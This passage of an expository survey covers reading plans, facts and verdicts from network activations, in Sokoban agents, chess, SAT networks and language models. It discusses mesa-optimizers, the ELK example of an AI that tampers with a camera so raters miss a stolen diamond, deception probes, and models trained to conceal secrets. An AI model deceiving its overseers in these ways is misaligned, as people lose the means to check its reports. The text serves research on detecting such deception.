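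The table compares the cases on the three checks from the first section. For NeuroUNSAT, the object to read from the network is a contradiction instead of a solution.

| Case | Can a weak procedure read a solution? | Is it correct? | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | Yes, by clustering | For 70% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas | Likely, but no intervention has tested it |
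| NeuroUNSAT | Yes, by clustering | In 98% of cases | It depends on the contradiction; nobody has tested the clusters |
| Colouring network | Only rough groups of vertices | For 3 of 1,024 graphs | Untested, and the correlation is hard to interpret |
| Travelling salesperson network | Nobody has extracted a tour | Unknown | Unknown; an estimate of tour length would explain the accuracy |
| 2-SAT transformer | Active neurons narrow down the candidates | Not measured | Partly; replacing the neurons preserves the answer if their activations are amplified |
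| Forest of Xu and colleagues | No, it uses only summary features | Does not apply | No, the answer depends on the features |
| Yes/no networks of Cameron and colleagues | No readout reported | Unknown | Unknown; statistics are the likelier explanation |

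## Sokoban agents: plans inside networks trained on reward

A network that plays a puzzle has to produce a solution move by move, whereas a network trained on yes/no labels only has to predict whether one exists. The playing network could still do this without holding a whole plan, if it could accurately estimate how many moves would remain after each possible move and choose the move that leaves the fewest. The search-to-decision reduction similarly builds an assignment from separate yes/no answers.

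The best-studied case is a recurrent network that learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward alone, with no plans in its training data. Researchers found planned routes in its activations, and when they changed those routes, the network usually followed the new ones.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so some mistakes are permanent, such as pushing a box into a corner. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as SAT, and large levels can have extremely long solutions. An attempt in these studies ends after about 120 moves, so anyone can quickly check a solution by playing it through.

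Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the network by reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely if they lead to more reward. The network received 10 points for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The training was model-free, meaning the network had no built-in simulator of the game and no search procedure.

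The network, called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), keeps a vector of 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. Each layer updates a square's vector using the vectors of the squares around it, much as a graph neural network uses messages from neighbours. The three layers run three times before every move, and each round is called a tick. The network then outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

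After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels of the kind it had trained on, compared with 92% for an ordinary convolutional network. Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still at the start of a level, which gave the network more ticks to process an unchanged board. These "thinking steps" raised the success rate on harder levels by about 5%, much as NeuroSAT solves more formulas with more iterations.

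*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, and a slight drop beyond 16. Without the extra steps, the agent sometimes pushed its first box onto a target too early. Agents can also give themselves more time to think. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes an agent that often walks in circles before it moves a box.

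Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. An agent that does better with extra time might be planning, but it might also be refining a cruder estimate of which move is best.

### Reading a route from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations of a DRC agent that solved 97.3% of new levels. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

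- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level, and from which direction it will do so next
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction the next such push will go

Each prediction is one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000, taking the correct values from what the agent went on to do. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and makes few false predictions. Averaging F1 over the five values keeps "never", by far the most common, from dominating the result. The table gives these averages for probes of the network's second layer and for baseline probes that received the board itself.

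| Prediction | Squares the probe receives | F1 from activations | F1 from the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 3 by 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 3 by 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

A single-square probe has only 160 weights and receives no information about the rest of the board, so it can't compute a route. But the single-square baseline has the same limit, so it is easy to beat. A network with random weights would be a harder baseline because it would also spread information between squares.

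Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of upcoming moves. Probes given the activations for the whole board predicted the move several steps ahead only a little better than probes given the board itself. The plan is therefore more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

To see how the plan forms, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps and applied the single-square probes after each of the 15 ticks. The probes' predictions, averaged over 1,000 levels, became more accurate over the 15 ticks. In individual levels, several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes a longer route that worked replaced an obvious but blocked one.

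### Making the agent take the long way round

The probes also provide a way to change the plan. A linear probe has one vector of weights, w, for each value it can predict. Adding the vector for "left" to the activations g of a square,

g ← g + w

should make the network represent a leftward move there. If the agent acts on its plan, its route should change too.

Bush and colleagues tested this on 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

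| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The evidence that the agent follows the plan is therefore that the probe vectors worked much more often than the random ones, especially in the third layer. In the paper's examples, the probes also decoded the long route from the network after the intervention.

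In another experiment, Bush and colleagues made the agent play better on 200 levels where a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor permanently. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps, but most of them when given enough steps. When they added a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, the agent solved many of the levels without thinking steps. The vectors substituted for the extra computation, which is hard to explain unless that computation had been improving the plan.

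### How the routes grow

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network and found that the plan can be read without a probe. A channel holds one number for every square of the board, and each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, for a total of 96. They inspected all 96 and identified 59 as "path channels". A typical one is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

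To test these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier ticks, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This lowered the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

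They also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for box probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Editing the channels that pass the next move to the output worked 99.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels are so close to the final decision.

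The plan starts at both the boxes and the targets. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 6. In an idealised version, the "right" channel first becomes active on squares 1 and 5, then on 2 and 4, and then on 3, where the two halves meet. The weights that connect neighbouring squares copy this activity one square forward or backward along the channel's direction. Weaker weights pass activity to a channel for a different direction, which lets a route turn. Because these weights are weaker, routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

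Walls produce negative activity. If a route runs into a wall, the same weights that extended the route carry the negative activity back along it. This erases the last few steps and allows another route to grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 512 levels by making the negative values positive. In the channels for distant moves, the change stopped the erasure in 85.1% of cases. In one level they show, the planned route then went straight through the wall. NeuroSAT seems to have no similar form of backtracking.

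The network also has to choose between routes, as NeuroSAT must choose between satisfying assignments. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so only the strongest stays active. When two routes are equally good, slight differences in the weights break the tie. After the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

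The network uses separate channels for moves within about ten steps and for later ones, so it can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions. A map with one arrow per square could hold only one of those directions. Once the first box has passed, the arrow for the second moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used this account to predict which weights to increase so that the network could solve larger levels. The network had trained only on small boards, and on larger ones its routes faded before they were complete. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, the network could solve a zigzag level of up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously failed above 15 by 15. This was a harder test of the account than fitting activations they had already seen.

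The researchers found similar channels and connections in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights. But they could not interpret 21 of the original network's channels, and they don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Small changes to a level sometimes change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

### Stronger on dependence, weaker on correctness

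The plan passes the first of the three checks about as well as NeuroSAT's assignments do, because neither a probe that receives one square nor a person who reads a single channel can solve a level from that alone. Unlike NeuroSAT's clustering, the probes needed labelled examples.

The evidence for correctness is weaker than for NeuroSAT. The Sokoban scores don't measure whether a whole plan solves the level, only how well the probes predict the agent's behaviour, square by square. Bush and colleagues note that the plans they decoded often have flaws, such as a missing arrow. The box probes find about 92% of the true pushes. If a level took 20 pushes and the errors were independent, the whole route would be readable in only

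0.92^20 ≈ 19%

of cases. Errors probably cluster in difficult levels, so the true figure could be much higher. Researchers could measure it by following only the decoded arrows and counting how many levels that solves.

The evidence that a network's output depends on the solution it builds internally is much stronger for Sokoban agents than for NeuroSAT, where no intervention has tested this. Two teams changed the plan inside different Sokoban networks, and the agents' moves changed as predicted. The agents took particular routes instead of just playing worse.

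A chess network can also compute the right plan and not follow it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this up to seven moves ahead, and Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also report parallel reasoning in Leela. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then studied 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes could read the player's next move in the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles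 the network solved, and disrupting the look-ahead made the winning first move less likely. The last layers had overridden the winning move, usually in favour of a quieter one. Changing the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles. An intervention can therefore show that a solution influences the output even when something else determines that output.

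### Does a network that searches have its own goal?

Safety researchers care about learned search partly because of an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents (quoted in NicholasKees and janus, *Searching for Search*, 2022). Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches for weights that earn a high reward. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer.

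Training selects for good behaviour on the training tasks, not directly for the right objective, so a network could learn an objective that leads to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere. If it were also good at search, it could pursue the wrong objective competently in situations its developers never tested.

Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour search because a short program that searches for good moves can replace a huge table listing a move for every position. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that a network has a fixed amount of computation and memory, and that search uses up both. Training doesn't strongly reward short descriptions, so it may favour a large collection of rules of thumb instead. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Sokoban levels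 are similar to those tasks, so finding search there is weak evidence that training produces it in general.

Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimizer and point to a difference between what it learned and what training rewarded. Each step reduces the reward, so shorter routes earn more. The network usually finds them, but only because a short route takes fewer ticks to connect. In one test, they gave it two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one.

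This shows that a learned search can follow a criterion that only approximates the reward. It is weaker evidence that the network represents its own objective. The preference for short routes comes from how quickly activity spreads, not from a stored score for each route, and the researchers describe the path channels only as similar to a value function. They consider the mismatch between the criterion and the reward harmless.

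A search procedure can also be tied to one narrow task. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", but says it can pursue only a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network's connections are similarly specialised, since they extend routes across a grid and would be of little use for anything else. NicholasKees and janus are more concerned about general-purpose search, which would have to take its target as an input and so could serve many goals. A commenter on the post about gradient descent makes the related point that a learned optimizer only has to pursue whatever training selects for, and needn't be ready to pursue a coherent goal of its own.

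Finding search in a network therefore doesn't show what goal the search serves. Researchers could test this in Sokoban by training an agent on levels where two goals always coincide, such as reaching a target and reaching a square of a certain colour. They could then use levels where the goals differ and see which squares the routes grow from.

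## Language models: reading facts the output does not state

A language model can write a false answer even when its activations contain the information needed for a correct one. It learned to predict human text, which contains many misconceptions, and later training may reward answers that people like but can't verify. If researchers could read facts from the activations, as they read assignments from NeuroSAT, they wouldn't have to rely on what the model writes.

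Facts read from a language model are harder to check than assignments. A program can quickly check an assignment against its formula, however the assignment was found. For a fact, researchers want to know both whether it is true and whether the model represents it as true. They can sometimes look up whether it is true, but they have no equivalent of the formula for checking whether the model represents it as true.

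### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera images and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions whose videos look good to them.

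Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Information that a model represents but doesn't state is called latent knowledge.

One way to extract it is to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's activations. People supply the training answers, so the training can only use situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in such training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the vault into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

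The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, compare the two reporters in a pair of worlds with identical videos:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond safe? | Human simulator: is the diamond safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

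Both reporters have the same loss on the training questions, so training could produce either. If people make any mistakes in their answers, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

Like the two formulas in a NeuroSAT training pair, the two worlds in the table look alike but have opposite answers. Unlike the formulas, which a SAT solver could label, the worlds could not be labeled by anyone watching the videos.

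### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method most similar to NeuroSAT's clustering readout. Both methods use no labels and rely on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers run the language model on both and record its activations at the end of each. These activations differ because the last word differs and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

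A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when one of them is zero, which keeps the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5. The probe's overall probability for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here are four possible results for the question about cats:

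| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Overall probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The top and bottom rows have the same loss, even though the probe gets the answer wrong in the bottom row. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. NeuroSAT's readout has the same ambiguity, and checking both candidate assignments against the formula resolves it. Burns and colleagues had no formula, so they used the test labels to pick the more accurate interpretation. They also suggest a way to choose without labels. If two statements are in different groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group containing that claim is the false one.

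Averaged over five language models and ten datasets of two-choice questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a linear probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. A variant even closer to NeuroSAT's readout takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and splits the pairs along the direction in which these differences vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1%.

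CCS also stayed accurate in one case where a model's answers got worse. The researchers added absurd answers to the start of the prompt, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, one of the models, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unusual, not because the added answers were false. The result shows that activations can stay informative when the output gets worse, but not that the model was concealing information.

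### Any yes/no property will do

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their consistency condition. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes/no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, so even a perfect truth probe could not achieve a lower loss.

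The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two simpler clustering methods fell to 50%. The simpler methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

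Another experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies, but it did not include her opinion about the text in question. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although those same probes did well on other topics. They differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The simpler methods still gave mostly correct answers.

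Clustering finds the most prominent division, which in NeuroUNSAT was between a contradiction and the rest of the formula. Anyone who mistook those clusters for a satisfying assignment would discover the error by checking the assignment against the formula. But if nobody already knew the correct answers, no comparable check would reveal that a probe had learned Alice's opinion rather than the correct answers.

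Adding more consistency conditions may not solve this. Representing the beliefs of many people and groups helps a language model predict what they write, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that these beliefs will also tend to be consistent. For example, the rule that two contradictory claims can't both be true holds for Alice's beliefs as well as for the facts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by changing how activations are normalised when another feature is more prominent than knowledge. That could help with "Banana" and "Shed", but it gives no obvious way to tell the model's own belief from one it attributes to someone else.

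### Control tasks and lie detectors

Probes trained on labels are usually more accurate than CCS, but they can also learn the wrong thing, for example by memorising. Hewitt and Liang measure memorisation with control tasks, such as predicting randomly assigned word tags in their part-of-speech experiment. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

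Measuring selectivity can change the conclusion of an experiment. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer of the language model ELMo than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 points against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore only mean that words are easier to identify there, not that it represents parts of speech better. Control tasks also help in designing probes. When Hewitt and Liang shrank a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on real parts of speech hardly changed.

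Control tasks are less useful for truth probes, because testing on new statements already rules out memorised answers. The greater danger is that a probe learns a feature that coincides with truth in both the training and the test data. For example, the researchers behind *Rift* (2026) collected honest answers and lies from a small language model about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on history scored a perfect 1.000 on the other two subjects. But every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompts.

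Other work suggests that this kind of problem is common. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that probes for deception gave false alarms on honest responses even in simple situations. Researchers often train such probes on pairs of contrasting instructions, such as one to be honest and one to deceive. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. The best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because they picked those probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested that similar gains are possible when the kind of deception is known in advance.

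Role-play is especially difficult for lie detectors because a model playing a character who believes something false will write falsehoods without necessarily trying to deceive anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on characters whose answers contradict the facts, and found failures on role-play and reliance on spurious correlations. The probes differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on 129,776 responses, while another reads the activations after the model is asked whether it has just lied. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier work found that lie detectors often fail on new kinds of lies, especially when the conversation doesn't reveal the lie. Reading activations would be most useful in those cases.

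### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Comparing answers to the same question removes some of these confounds, since every candidate comes with the same prompt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this approach to test whether language models encode more facts than they express. They measure knowledge of a fact as

K = correct–incorrect pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all correct–incorrect pairs

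Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if ranking answers by its internal activations gives a higher K than any ranking based on its output probabilities.

The researchers asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model marked them correct or incorrect. If the reference answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. For the internal ranking, they trained a linear probe on separate questions to predict whether an answer was correct.

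The table shows how Gemma, one of the three models, scored answers to the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
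| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best of three rankings based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The definition requires the probe to beat every such ranking, but only three were tested, so a better prompt could still narrow the gap.

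For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 generated answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The probe probably hadn't just learned which answers the model tends to produce. Its correct training examples were the model's most likely answers and its incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so a probe that had learned to recognise likely answers would have ranked these reference answers low.

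But "knowledge" has a narrow meaning here. Gemma counts as having perfect knowledge of the Volvo B58, yet the probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8%. These correct answers only had to score highest among six candidates. The probe also has to be given candidate answers, whereas NeuroSAT's readout produces an assignment without being given any. Gekhman and colleagues have shown that models can recognise some answers they can't find, which is closer to checking a solution than to constructing one.

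The practical gain is modest for the same reason. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 generated answers the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

### Models that describe activations

A newer kind of readout produces whole sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The question contains placeholder words, and the researchers add an activation vector v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

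h ← h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle learns three tasks from about a million examples: answering questions about the instructions a model received, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the activations.

Unlike a weak readout, an activation oracle is an entire language model with its own knowledge and reasoning. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested an earlier method of the same type on questions such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave a language model the question and the original text instead of the activations. With Llama, both approaches answered 64% of the questions correctly. With Ministral, the text-only approach did better, at 68% against 61%. They also reconstructed much of the original text from the activations. A model that describes activations could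 therefore recover the text and answer from its own knowledge, without revealing anything else about the model it is supposed to describe.

To check for this, they trained facts about fictional people into the target model only, then gave it a text containing only a person's name. The describers often answered from their own knowledge instead of the target's. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with questions such as a fictional person's favourite food. Their oracles were right about 14% of the time for models with public weights, compared with about 5% without the training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. So some of the information comes from the target model, but most of the answers are wrong. The oracles also don't indicate when they are guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details, vagueness and the lack of a way to verify answers among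 the oracles' main problems.

In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which provides a check on them. But a description can pass this check without being useful, because repeating the text that produced the activation would also work. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models are first trained on Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

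Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions contain anything that the model can't report from the text. They chose facts about a text that help predict its next words: a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B about each fact in 32 ways, giving it either the text or descriptions of its activations at four to eight points in the text. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, which shows that the text contained information that Qwen3-8B didn't report when asked but that the descriptions made available.

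The descriptions became less informative about a book's period after the first 100 training steps, even as the reconstructions kept improving. A low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that a description contains what an auditor wants to know.

### Creating cases with a known answer

Researchers can make up for the missing formula by training a model to hold a secret they have chosen. *Activation Oracles* uses 20 versions of Gemma, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle, which reads the model's activations, named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. For models that follow hidden instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the study's three kinds of secret, however, reading activations did worse than a method that used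 only the model's output, such as having the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is".

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a Taboo version and described the difference in words. This recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo versions they tested.

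*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies the same idea to knowledge that a model contradicts in its output. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. When a model's output was wrong, linear probes on its middle layers usually gave the right answer. This is close to what a direct translator should do, and the researchers could confirm it because they knew both the right answer and the error they had trained into the model.

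A third approach is to run the model again. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed, to learn whether the mark had misled it. They then tested whether a description of the model's activations also revealed this. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and they suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

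These tests measure how often a readout is right, but they don't verify what it finds in a new case. A satisfying assignment can be checked against the formula, but a description of a model's belief is only as trustworthy as the readout's record on similar cases. The same is true of a "no" from NeuroSAT. Secrets that researchers train into a model may also be easier to find than beliefs it picked up in ordinary training. To reduce that risk, the Taboo models' developers mixed 90% ordinary conversation into the training data, but Karvonen and colleagues still consider such models much simpler than real ones.

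A readout that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that further training can cause an oracle to miss particular concepts that are present in the activations. An auditor would need to test the oracle on known examples of a concept before treating its absence from the answers as evidence that the activations lack it.

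## Language models: reading reasoning that is not written out

A language model may have stored a fact during training, but it has to compute the solution to a new problem. It can do part of that computation without writing it down. Researchers have found such unwritten steps in models that generate text. They have much less evidence about models that output only a verdict, which are more similar to NeuroSAT.

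### Reward models and judges

To make a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which scores possible next words, with one that outputs a single number for the quality of a text. They then use these numbers to train or guide other models. Unlike NeuroSAT, a reward model usually receives a proposed solution along with the problem, so it can check the proposed solution for flaws without constructing its own solution.

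Apparently no published study has extracted a reward model's own solution to a problem from its activations. One reason may be a lack of tools. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, researchers have built interpretability tools almost entirely for models that generate text, and many of these tools rely on a layer that reward models lack.

Some evidence suggests that reward models can judge a proposed solution without constructing their own. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that they still worked well when the question was missing, but were very sensitive to missing reasoning steps. A model can't solve a problem it hasn't received, except to the extent that the proposed solution reveals the problem.

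Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, studied a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. Its scores helped ordinary mathematical models choose better steps but didn't help reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers split the scoring model's activations into 32,768 features, each active on only a small share of text, and found 50 that were more active on text from reasoning models. Of these, 40 responded to formatting, such as whitespace and punctuation, and 10 to mathematical content.

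This doesn't mean that 80% of the scoring depends on formatting. The researchers selected features that distinguish two styles of writing, so many of them naturally concern style. They also read the features from ordinary runs, which doesn't show how much each one affects the score.

Even if a probe found solutions in a reward model, they might not come from its training on scores, because the language model it was built from could probably already solve some of the problems. Researchers would need to run the same probe on the original model and see whether the solutions are easier to read in the reward model.

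Developers also ask ordinary language models to judge which of two answers is better. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 such judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes of their activations reached 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so the probes might have learned little more than to detect length. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

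These probes recover a better verdict but not a solution. Mukherjee and Sitaram also showed that changing a judge's activations can change its verdict, but they don't claim that the judges normally use the information the probes found.

### Training on true or false

The training most similar to NeuroSAT's is in an experiment by Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to label a statement as true or false given a list of facts and rules. Every problem needed at most one step of deduction.

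They read the model's attention, which determines how much the last position draws on each statement in the list, rather than its activations. A simple classifier used the attention to predict which statements belong to the proof and then, given the right statements, where each one comes in the proof. In the table, a score of 0 means the classifier did no better than it does with the attention of a network with random weights, and 100 is perfect.

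| Statements in the list | Which ones belong to the proof? | Where does each stand in it? |
|---|---|---|
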